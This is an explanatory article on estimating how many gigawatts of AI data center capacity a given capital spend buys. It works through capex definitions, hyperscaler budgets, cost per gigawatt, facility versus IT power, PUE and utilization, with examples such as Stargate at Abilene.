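# Converting AI capital spending into gigawatts of computing capacity

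## Capital spending, gigawatts and the basic division

Converting AI capital spending into gigawatts means estimating how much new computing capacity a given investment will buy, measured by the power that the computers and their buildings can draw. Companies that develop or host AI usually announce their plans in dollars, while the utilities that supply their data centers use gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. A few plans include both figures. OpenAI (2025) put Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, at $500 billion and 10 GW.

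Other plans give only a budget. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026. How many gigawatts that buys depends on what the money pays for.

### What an AI data center contains

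An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and then run them for users. Most of the calculating is done by accelerator chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and a rack is a cabinet, a little over two meters tall, that holds a stack of servers. Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the processors in one of these racks use over 100 kilowatts (kW), enough for about 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10 kW.

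Builders pack the chips this tightly to let them exchange data quickly. Cables and switches connect the chips within each rack and between racks, and a large training job may use many thousands of chips at once.

Practically all of the electricity ends up as heat. Fans and air conditioning can cool a cabinet that draws 10 kW but not one that draws 100 kW, so in an AI data center a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. This equipment is so bulky that analysts use satellite photographs of it to estimate how much power a site uses. A substation connects the site to the grid, some sites burn natural gas in their own turbines, and diesel generators provide backup power during outages. The plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which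 Amazon is building for the AI developer Anthropic, include 238 emergency generators.

Accelerator chips use less than half of a site's power, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Other computing equipment uses much of the rest. Epoch AI, in the *Methodology* for its database of data centers, assumes that processors, memory, networking and other hardware use about 0.74 watts for every watt the accelerators use. Cooling and electrical losses add to the total.

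At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe plans eight buildings with 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in each. Epoch AI's best estimate is that each building will draw 147 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts). That is just under 3 kilowatts per GPU, about as much as two electric space heaters.

### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines it as spending to acquire, add to or improve property, plant and equipment, including land, structures and machinery. Everything described above, from the chips to the substation, is capex. Electricity, wages, water and repairs are instead running costs, which the owner pays for as long as the site operates.

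Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of a campus that draws 200 MW in total. About 167 MW of that reaches the computing equipment, enough for roughly 1,170 of Nvidia's newer 72-GPU racks at 142 kW each. The campus costs $8.2 billion: about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. According to an earlier draft, most of the equipment spending goes to GPU servers, and the rest covers networking, storage, control machines and rack assembly.

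About two-thirds of the capital spending on an AI data center goes into the machines inside it, so a company can put up the shell, connect it to the grid and still have most of its spending ahead of it.

### Watts, watt-hours and computing speed

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses electricity. A watt-hour is a unit of energy, the amount of electricity used over a period. The US Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. In ten hours, the bulb would use 400 watt-hours, but its power would still be 40 watts.

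A 1 GW data center can draw a billion watts at a given moment. If it did so without pause for a year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, a little less than the city of Seattle does. Real sites use less because some machines sit idle or need maintenance, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity. The phrase "gigawatts per year" can be confusing because a watt already measures energy per unit of time. A company that says it will build 5 GW a year is describing how fast its capacity will grow, not how much energy it will use.

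The conversion starts from capital costs and mostly ignores the electricity bill because electricity, though it may be hard to get, is a small part of a site's yearly cost. Epoch AI has modeled that cost for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment. In its model, the site runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site therefore uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of about $590 million. The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the equipment and buildings spread over their useful lives, so electricity makes up only about 7% of the total.

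Computing speed, which neither watts nor dollars measure, is usually given in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of elementary calculations on decimal numbers that a chip can perform each second. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, which Epoch AI takes to be 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. These are peak speeds from manufacturers' data sheets, and chips in use run slower.

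The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt varies from site to site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the finished Abilene site at 1.2 GW and 1.0 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.8 million per gigawatt. A second Texas site, in Shackelford County, should reach 2 GW and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, or 2.1 million per gigawatt. The second ratio is much less certain, because Epoch AI knows the chips at Abilene from the developer's disclosures but projected those at Shackelford from the trend in energy efficiency.

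### Who needs the conversion

Grid planners need to convert spending into gigawatts because power lines and generating plants take years to build, and a technology company's budget may become public well before its requests for power. Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

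Bad estimates of data centers' electricity demand can be expensive. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Some industry observers blame flawed forecasts by the regional grid operator and doubt that actual load grew much.

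Planners also have to distinguish yearly spending from total capacity. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency expects five large technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026 and data centers' electricity use to double by 2030. These forecasts are compatible because a year's spending adds to existing capacity, so spending can grow much faster than electricity use.

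Forecasters of AI progress estimate future computing power because it is one of the main inputs to AI development. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, counts only chips that perform at about the level of Nvidia's best 2021 model or above. Forecasters can convert dollars into gigawatts, gigawatts into H100-equivalents, and H100-equivalents into training runs. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at about 10^26 operations. At its peak speed of about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, the finished Abilene site would perform that many in 14 hours. An actual run would take longer, but only days even with a generous allowance for inefficiency.

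Investors mostly want to know whether a plan is possible. In the autumn of 2026, Elon Musk said he was "highly confident" that SpaceX, his rocket company, which also builds AI data centers, could add 10 GW in 2027. Tom's Hardware reported in *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* that analysts checked this by counting the gas turbines on site and looking up how many the company may keep running under emissions rules. They found about 9 GW of potential capacity across the locations they track, and concluded that the target was achievable if a lot went right.

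At $50 billion per gigawatt, SpaceX's planned 10 GW would cost $500 billion, more than half of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five biggest spenders to spend in total in 2026. The plan may still be possible, but an investor would want to know whether SpaceX would pay over several years, use other people's money, or count buildings that do not yet have chips in them.

### The formula

The conversion is a division with two corrections:

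gigawatts added = spending × new-capacity share × timing factor ÷ cost per gigawatt

- *Spending* is the capital expenditure of a company, or a group of companies, over a stated period, usually a year.
- *New-capacity share* is the fraction of that spending that pays for additional AI capacity.
- *Timing factor* is the ratio of the capacity that operators switch on in a year to the capacity that the year's spending will eventually pay for.
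- *Cost per gigawatt* is the capital cost of one gigawatt of capacity. It needs a basis (the computing equipment alone, or the whole site) and a scope (which purchases the figure includes).

Dividing spending in dollars by cost in dollars per gigawatt gives gigawatts. The share and the timing factor have no units. The share cannot exceed 1, but the timing factor can in a year when companies cut their budgets while sites they paid for earlier are still opening. During a boom, the timing factor will normally be below 1.

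Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States over 2025–2032, at a cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt. Dividing the investment by the cost per gigawatt gives 251 GW, but Van Nieuwerburgh expects only 183 GW to be complete by 2032, because part of the money goes into sites that open later. If the cost per gigawatt holds steady, the timing factor is about 0.73 over the eight years.

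The simplest version of the calculation sets both corrections to 1 and divides. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that "each gigawatt data center is $50 billion", a price that, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, includes the land, building, power and cooling as well as the computing equipment. At that price:

$500 billion ÷ $50 billion per GW = 10 GW

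This matches the capacity that OpenAI attached to its $500 billion, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same announcement, OpenAI put the sites that Stargate had lined up by September 2025 at nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion, or more than $57 billion per gigawatt. It also described an agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 GW, worth more than $300 billion over five years, or at least $67 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI did not break down either sum, and the five-year agreement may well cover more than construction.

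The corrections multiply. In a hypothetical case where 70% of the $500 billion went to new AI capacity and the timing factor were also 0.7, the estimate would fall from 10 GW to 4.9 GW.

The simple division can go wrong for four reasons. Some of the dollars may buy things other than new AI capacity. Companies are inconsistent about whether a gigawatt refers to the computing equipment or the whole site. Estimates of the price per gigawatt differ, and the price changes as chips do. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt for a whole site, the same $500 billion would buy nearly 17 GW. Capacity also arrives well after the announcement. In April 2026, fifteen months after Stargate's launch, Epoch AI estimated that 0.3 GW was running, out of more than 9 GW that the partners plan to have by 2029.

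## Which dollars buy new AI capacity

The formula starts with spending, but companies and analysts use "AI spending" to mean very different sums. Some are bills a company has already paid, while others are forecasts, or promises that run into the 2030s. Only capex belongs in the formula, and each dollar should be counted once.

### Kinds of spending figure

The narrowest figure is cash capex, the money a company pays for property and equipment during a period. Some companies also count finance leases, which are rentals on terms close to a purchase. These leases usually last for most of the asset's useful life or transfer ownership to the tenant at the end. The tenant records roughly the asset's full value when the lease begins, though it pays over many years. An operating lease is an ordinary rental whose payments are running costs.

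Microsoft counts finance leases as capex and leaves operating leases out. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, it reported $41 billion of capex. It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment and took on $5.6 billion of finance leases. (The two parts add up to slightly more than the total, probably because Microsoft does not always pay for equipment in the quarter it arrives.)

Whether a lease is classified as a finance lease or an operating lease depends on accounting estimates. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the estimated useful life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building's life but only 60% of a 25-year building's, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which don't count toward its capex. CFO Dive reported that the company's capex forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion.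 Microsoft said its investment plans had not otherwise changed, but at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, the $15 billion reduction would look like the loss of more than a third of a gigawatt.

Guidance is a company's forecast of its own capex, usually updated every quarter. It can be wrong even over short periods. In July, Microsoft told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capex in the following quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*).

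Purchase commitments are contracts for future deliveries. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of them at the end of September 2026, more than four times its expected capex for the whole year. Most of this money will become capex or running costs over several years, so a forecaster who adds it to later years' capex counts some of it twice. The same is true of leases that companies have signed but that have not yet started. The investment firm PIMCO puts these at $822 billion for the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers). Microsoft alone has $329.1 billion of them, according to Trading Center's *Azioni Microsoft, cassa dopo gli investimenti in calo*. These leases start between fiscal 2027 and 2033 and last up to 20 years.

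Rent is what a company pays to use somebody else's data center or chips. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs and a little over 300 MW. *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026) puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. Dividing $45 billion by 0.3 GW gives $150 billion per gigawatt, about three times Huang's price for building one. That figure can't be used as a construction cost, because the rent also has to cover electricity, staff and profit, and the profit may be large while computing power is scarce.

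### Fiscal years and customer prepayments

Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, so its fiscal 2026 began in July 2025. At least five figures are available for its "2026" capital spending. Two cover the fiscal year and come from Trading Center and Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. The other three are guidance for the calendar year.

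| Microsoft's "2026" capital spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash paid, fiscal 2026 | $115.9 billion |
| Capex including finance leases, fiscal 2026 | more than $145 billion |
| Guidance for calendar 2026, before July | $190 billion |
| Guidance for calendar 2026, July | about $175 billion |
| Guidance for calendar 2026, October | $170 billion |

At $41 billion per gigawatt, the smallest of these would buy 2.8 GW and the largest 4.6 GW.

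The October cut was due to a delay, not accounting. Microsoft rents some of its GPUs from other providers, and Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reported that part of that capacity would arrive later than planned. Microsoft's capex evidently includes at least some of these rentals, presumably as finance leases.

Oracle also publishes two capex figures. Oracle (2026) reported $55.7 billion of capex for fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, and a "net cash outlay" of $47.7 billion, which excludes $4.6 billion that customers had prepaid and $3.3 billion of short-term financing connected with its manufacturers. For the year to May 2027, Oracle expects to spend $70 billion, plus $20 billion to $25 billion covered by prepayments, which would widen the gap, according to The Business Times' *Oracle’s cloud sales beat estimates as surging AI demand outpaces supply* (2026).

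The higher figure is the right one for estimating gigawatts, because a GPU draws the same power whoever paid for it. But that figure still omits the GPUs that some customers buy themselves and hand over for Oracle to run, since those never enter Oracle's capex. Oracle says the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts now totals $75 billion, but it doesn't say how much is customer-supplied.

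### Comparing the 2026 totals

In October 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, and Microsoft $170 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. In January, Fitzgerald's total for the same companies was a little over $640 billion.

This sum mixes definitions, because Amazon's guidance is for cash capex and Microsoft's includes finance leases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts both cash spending and new finance leases for each company, using its regulatory filings. By that measure, the four companies and Oracle spent nearly $500 billion in 2025, and would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. Leases may account for much of the difference between the 2025 figure and Van Nieuwerburgh's lower "more than $400 billion".

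Van Nieuwerburgh's 2026 forecast of more than $800 billion agrees well with the five companies' guidance. If Oracle spends evenly within each fiscal year, its calendar 2026 capex is about $77 billion before deducting prepayments, and the five-company total is roughly $800 billion to $820 billion.

BofA's estimate is harder to reconcile. In August, its analysts put the 2026 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft above $860 billion, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The companies' guidance at the time totaled at most $745 billion. By the end of September, the four had spent a little over $515 billion. To reach $860 billion, they would have to spend about $345 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly two-thirds more than the record $210 billion in the third. Either BofA counts something that the companies leave out, such as more of their leases, or its forecast is too high.

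A second BofA estimate suggests that much of the $860 billion is not for data centers. In October, the bank put worldwide data center spending at $1 trillion for 2026. If all of the four companies' $860 billion went to data centers, only $140 billion would be left for everyone else, including Oracle, SpaceX and all of China. The guidance total is therefore the safer starting point for a conversion, though it may be somewhat low because it omits Amazon's finance leases.

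### Sites counted twice and sites missed

Several companies can announce spending on the same data center. OpenAI plans to use an 8 GW campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is to build. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing the first phase, of 4.25 GW. OpenAI's rent, SB Energy's construction budget and Nvidia's guarantee all relate to the same buildings, so adding them together would count one campus two or three times. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless a payment fails, and its $1.5 billion investment is presumably part of what SB Energy will spend.

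Recording each asset only in the accounts of the company that buys it avoids double counting. The rule also excludes investments that chip companies make in their own customers. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI and ended up with a $30 billion stake. Any of that money that OpenAI spends buying or renting Nvidia's chips will appear again in the capex of whoever owns the chips.

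The largest overlap is between AI developers and cloud companies. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. According to a German market report of December 2026, *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*, much of this sum is in the order books of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies are already spending capex to fill the orders, so adding OpenAI's $750 billion to their capex would count many of the same chips twice.

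The opposite mistake is to leave out a site because its user does not own it. The cost of Anthropic's 300 MW at Colossus 1 appears in the capex of SpaceX, which is not one of the five companies in the usual totals. Google also rents from SpaceX, paying $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs until June 2029. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It will lease the buildings once they are ready, in 2028 and 2029. At most about $8 billion of the cost could appear in Meta's capex before then, and outside investors will supply the other $33 billion.

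This kind of financing is common. *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025), a set of charts from the Japanese bank MUFG, breaks down the bank's forecast of $2.9 trillion in global data center spending from 2025 to 2028. Hyperscalers' own cash flow covers $1.4 trillion, about half, and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) covers $800 billion. Hyperscalers also borrow to pay for capex, so they probably fund more than half of the total, but the rest is still too large to ignore in an estimate of the world's new AI capacity.

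A forecaster estimating how much capacity the world is adding should add up the owners' capex and ignore rent. Estimating how much capacity OpenAI or Anthropic will have requires their rental contracts, preferably stated in gigawatts.

### Targets stated in dollars and gigawatts

Among announcements that give both dollars and gigawatts, the implied cost per gigawatt ranges from $20 billion to $67 billion, mostly because the dollars pay for different things.

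| Target | Dollars | Capacity | Implied cost per GW | What the dollars are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, original plan | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion | Investment |
| Stargate sites lined up by September 2025 | over $400 billion | nearly 7 GW | over $57 billion | Investment over three years |
| OpenAI's agreement with Oracle | over $300 billion | up to 4.5 GW | at least $67 billion | Payments over five years |
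| OpenAI's plans to 2030 | $600–856 billion | 30 GW | $20–29 billion | OpenAI's spending on computing power |

OpenAI calls the first two sums investment, which makes them the closest to capex. The capacity in the second row also covers projects with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Both figures in that row are rounded. If "over $400 billion" were $420 billion and "nearly 7 gigawatts" were 6.8, the implied cost would be about $62 billion per gigawatt.

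The dollars in the third row are rent that OpenAI pays to use sites Oracle builds and runs. At $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW, the rent is at least $13 billion per gigawatt per year. The owner's yearly cost in Epoch AI's model is $8.5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. The difference would cover Oracle's profit and the risk that OpenAI cannot pay. The comparison is rough because OpenAI will not have all 4.5 GW from the first day.

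The length of the contract matters as much as its price. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* reported the same 4.5 GW as a $30 billion project, or less than $7 billion per gigawatt. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, the buildings and power infrastructure cost about $13 billion per gigawatt, before any chips. The $30 billion therefore makes sense only as a yearly payment.

The fourth row pairs a changing spending total with a capacity target. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. In April, Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reported the company's capacity target. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase in the spending total. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, later found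 an even higher figure in an investor presentation from the same month.

Dividing these dollars by 30 GW understates the cost of capacity. The spending total stops in 2030, so it includes only a year or two of rent for a data center that opens in 2029, even though the 30 GW includes that data center's full power. The 30 GW also seems to be OpenAI's total capacity in 2030, including sites that were already running when it set the target.

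OpenAI has also changed what the original Stargate target means. By the end of April 2026 it had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. Stargate is now a brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 of the 10 GW come from Amazon, which was not an original partner. OpenAI has also paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway. The $500 billion may therefore not pay for the 10 GW now under contract, so the two numbers together are no longer reliable evidence of what a gigawatt costs.

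### The AI share of capital spending

The hyperscalers also buy things that have little to do with AI, such as ordinary cloud servers, offices and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The most widely quoted estimate, which HuffPost Greece attributes to the credit research firm CreditSights, is that about 75% of their 2026 capex goes to AI. MUFG gives the same share, with $450 billion of about $600 billion going to servers, GPUs, data centers and equipment for AI rather than traditional cloud computing.

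The estimate dates from late 2025. That November, CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast that the five largest companies would spend $602 billion in 2026. By February, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* had raised the forecast to about $750 billion, and the companies' guidance now implies more than $800 billion. If spending on everything except AI had stayed at $150 billion while the total rose to $800 billion, the AI share would now be about 81%.

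Other spending has probably grown too. Amazon says customers who invest in AI also use more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking. Microsoft says it is buying both CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs because its customers combine AI with other software. These purchases are also hard to classify, since an analyst could reasonably count a CPU that runs programs for an AI agent as either AI or ordinary cloud equipment.

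The companies' accounts allow only a partial check, because they divide capex by type of asset or by business and do not separate out AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, or 65%. If that share holds for the year, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion will go to other businesses, which is about a tenth of the four companies' total. The AI share would then be 75% if ordinary cloud computing at all four companies took roughly another 15% of the total, which is plausible. However, Alphabet's statement that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments suggests a higher share.

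This evidence fits an AI share of 70% to 80%. The midpoint of the four companies' guidance for 2026 is $730 billion, so about $510 billion to $585 billion would go to AI. The new-capacity share in the formula is somewhat lower than the AI share because some AI spending replaces old chips. Spending on sites that open in later years still counts toward the new-capacity share, because the timing factor accounts for the delay.

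## Which gigawatts are being counted

The Stargate site at Abilene has a facility capacity of 1.2 GW, which is the power the whole site can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists its IT capacity, the power available to the computing equipment, as 824 MW. Companies that announce gigawatts often don't say which capacity they mean.

### From the chip to the grid

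A chip's thermal design power is the most heat its cooling system has to remove, and in practice it serves as the chip's maximum power rating. *EnergAIzer* (2026) gives ratings of 700 watts for an H100 and 1,200 watts for the Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Chips can come close to these limits. H100s drew about 695 watts in a benchmark test in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

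The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack therefore need about 86 kW, but the whole rack needs up to 132 kW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Vertiv and Nvidia collab on 7MW reference architecture for GB200 NVL72*. Ordinary processors, memory and network switches use much of the difference, and some is lost as heat when the voltage is stepped down. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 4–6% in the rack's power supplies and another 8–12% in the regulators on the circuit boards.

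Epoch AI multiplies GPU server power by 1.14 to include the data center's other storage and networking equipment, which gives the IT capacity. To account for cooling, lighting and the electrical losses upstream of the computers, it multiplies IT capacity by a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to have efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Applied to one of the eight buildings at Abilene, these steps give:

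| Level | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 GPUs × 1.2 kW | 60 MW |
| Servers | × 1.53 (132 kW per rack ÷ 86 kW of chips) | 92 MW |
| IT capacity | × 1.14 | 104 MW |
| Facility capacity | × 1.4 | 146 MW |

The result is very close to Epoch AI's best estimate of 147 MW, though the two are not independent because they share several assumptions.

The last level is the grid connection. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) defines its capacity as the maximum power that a data center requests from the utility, which covers the whole facility plus a safety margin. The request can therefore exceed the facility's capacity. If the site has its own power plant, the request can be smaller than the facility's capacity, or there may be no request at all. Abilene, for example, started out on gas turbines, with a grid connection to follow.

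### Why the peak ratio exceeds the yearly average

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, usually over a year. Epoch AI's cost model uses a PUE of 1.14, Van Nieuwerburgh uses 1.2, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of facility to IT capacity of about 1.3. Epoch AI's database now covers 96 sites with 19.6 GW of facility capacity and 15.1 GW of IT capacity, which gives the same ratio.

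The 1.14 is a ratio of energy averaged over the year, while the 1.3 is a ratio of capacities, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE. Cooling takes far less power on a winter night than on a summer afternoon, when chillers have to push heat into air that is already hot. Simulations in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) show this seasonal swing even for a highly efficient AI data center in Virginia or Texas. The site's electrical equipment has to be large enough for the hottest afternoon. Operators often install only as many computers as the site can power and cool in the hottest weather, which leaves some of its power unused for the rest of the year.

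In Epoch AI's cost model, a site with 1 GW of IT capacity uses an average of 710 MW for computing and about 100 MW for cooling and losses. With a peak ratio of 1.3, the site would have 300 MW available for cooling and losses, and even a ratio of 1.2 would provide 200 MW.

An average PUE is right for estimating electricity bills but underestimates facility capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates the peak power of computing clusters by multiplying chip power, the number of chips, an allowance for other hardware, and an average PUE, which was 1.14 for AI data centers in 2023. Using Epoch AI's peak ratios instead would raise the estimates by 5% to 23%.

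Van Nieuwerburgh uses a PUE of 1.2 to convert one capacity into another, so it works as a peak ratio, and it matches Epoch AI's default for hyperscalers. That ratio is behind the figures for the 200 MW campus:

200 MW ÷ 1.2 = 166.7 MW of IT capacity

166.7 MW ÷ 142 kW per rack ≈ 1,170 racks

At a ratio of 1.3, the same campus would have 154 MW of IT capacity and about 1,080 racks. Mistakenly using the yearly average of 1.14 would give about 1,235 racks.

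The 142 kW per rack is also a design limit rather than typical use. Vertiv (2025), which makes power and cooling equipment, announced a design for Nvidia's GB300 racks that supports "up to 142kW" each. Lenovo rates its version of the rack at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. More importantly, the division assigns all of the IT capacity to GPU racks, leaving none for separate storage and networking equipment. Using Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 to allow for that equipment, the campus would have room for about 1,030 racks, 12% fewer.

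### How the basis changes the price

Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt refers to facility capacity. Per gigawatt of IT capacity, the same campus costs $49 billion.

Epoch AI's prices are harder to follow because they are quoted on three different bases. In November 2025, it gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and "closer to $30B" per gigawatt of facility power. Dividing $44 billion by the facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3 gives about $34 billion, which is higher than the quoted facility figure.

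The rest of the gap comes from the storage and networking outside the servers. Epoch AI's current documentation gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the 1.14 allowance links this to the older price:

$44 billion per GW of server power ÷ 1.14 = $38.6 billion per GW of IT power

$38.6 billion per GW of IT power ÷ 1.3 = $29.7 billion per GW of facility power

Epoch AI doesn't state this derivation, but the components of the price support it. The older figure was $30 billion for IT hardware plus $14 billion for everything else. Dividing each by 1.14 gives about $26 billion and $12 billion, the two components of the current figure.

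Estimates of cost per gigawatt can look closer than they are when they use different measures of capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is per gigawatt of facility capacity, while Epoch AI's $38 billion is per gigawatt of IT capacity. On the same basis, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is about 30% to 40% higher.

A low price per facility gigawatt can also be a sign of inefficiency. If IT capacity costs $38 billion per gigawatt, a site with a peak ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 costs about $32 billion per facility gigawatt, and a site with a ratio of 1.4 costs about $27 billion. A dollar buys the same IT capacity at both sites, but the second has a lower price per facility gigawatt because more of its power goes to cooling.

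The formula gives capacity in the same kind of gigawatts, facility or IT, as the cost per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's prices, $500 billion buys 17 GW of facility capacity, or 13 GW of IT capacity. Someone who mistook the 17 GW for IT capacity would overestimate the number of chips by more than a quarter.

### From capacity to yearly energy

To find how much electricity a site uses, multiply its capacity by its utilization, the average power it draws as a fraction of the maximum. The 71% in Epoch AI's cost model is the average of four estimates collected by Tyler Norris, who writes about data centers and the grid. It gives the model's yearly total for 1 GW of IT capacity:

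1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year

The PUE here is the yearly average because the result is a year's energy.

Utilization is easy to confuse with load factor, which is average demand divided by the highest demand the site reached. Norris gives the example of a data center with a load factor of 90% whose highest demand is only 80% of its rated capacity, so its utilization is 72%. A utility that sees steady demand from a data center may therefore estimate the load factor correctly but overestimate how much of the site's capacity is in use.

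A utilization rate also depends on which capacity it is measured against. At the average use in Epoch AI's model, a site with 1 GW of IT capacity draws 0.81 GW, including cooling. That is 81% of its IT capacity, or 62% of its facility capacity if that is 1.3 GW. The 62% figure is at the bottom of the 62–75% range that *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites for AI training facilities. Smith and colleagues use a rough figure of 50% of grid connection capacity for data centers of all kinds, partly because sites request spare capacity in case equipment fails.

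| What the 1 GW refers to | Average draw | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| IT capacity | 0.81 GW | 7.1 TWh |
| Facility capacity | 0.62 GW | 5.5 TWh |
| Grid connection | 0.50 GW | 4.4 TWh |

The 71% could be too high for data centers that mostly run models for users. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models work at 80% of their maximum computing rate. They expect servers that answer users' requests to average 20% in 2030, because operators need enough machines for the busiest hours. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power. If a working server drew its full rated power, average draw would be 84% of the rating for training and 36% for answering requests. Smith and colleagues expect training to account for about a fifth of AI servers' power by 2030, so the average across all of them would be at most 46%.

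Smith and colleagues' figure is much lower than Epoch AI's 71%, and there is little measured data to show which is right. Their figure comes from industry experts, and they say that nobody has verified it. It may be too low for companies short of computing power, since they can fill hours of low demand with training and other work that can wait. The difference greatly affects electricity use but not the conversion from dollars, because an idle data center costs as much to build as a busy one.

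In one of the researchers' scenarios, raising both the idle power and the utilization of servers that answer requests increases US data centers' electricity use in 2030 from 649 TWh to 782 TWh, but the amount of equipment and the capacity it needs stay the same.

Forecasters also make errors in the other direction, when they convert energy into capacity. Spread evenly over the year, 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW. At 50% use, supplying that much requires 148 GW of grid connections, so a planner who treated the average as the capacity would underestimate it by half. Both numbers cover all data centers, not only those for AI.

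### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

A gigawatt in a press release may refer to a proposal, a signed contract, a building site or a working data center. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had contracts for 10 GW in the United States, while Stargate had about 0.3 GW running.

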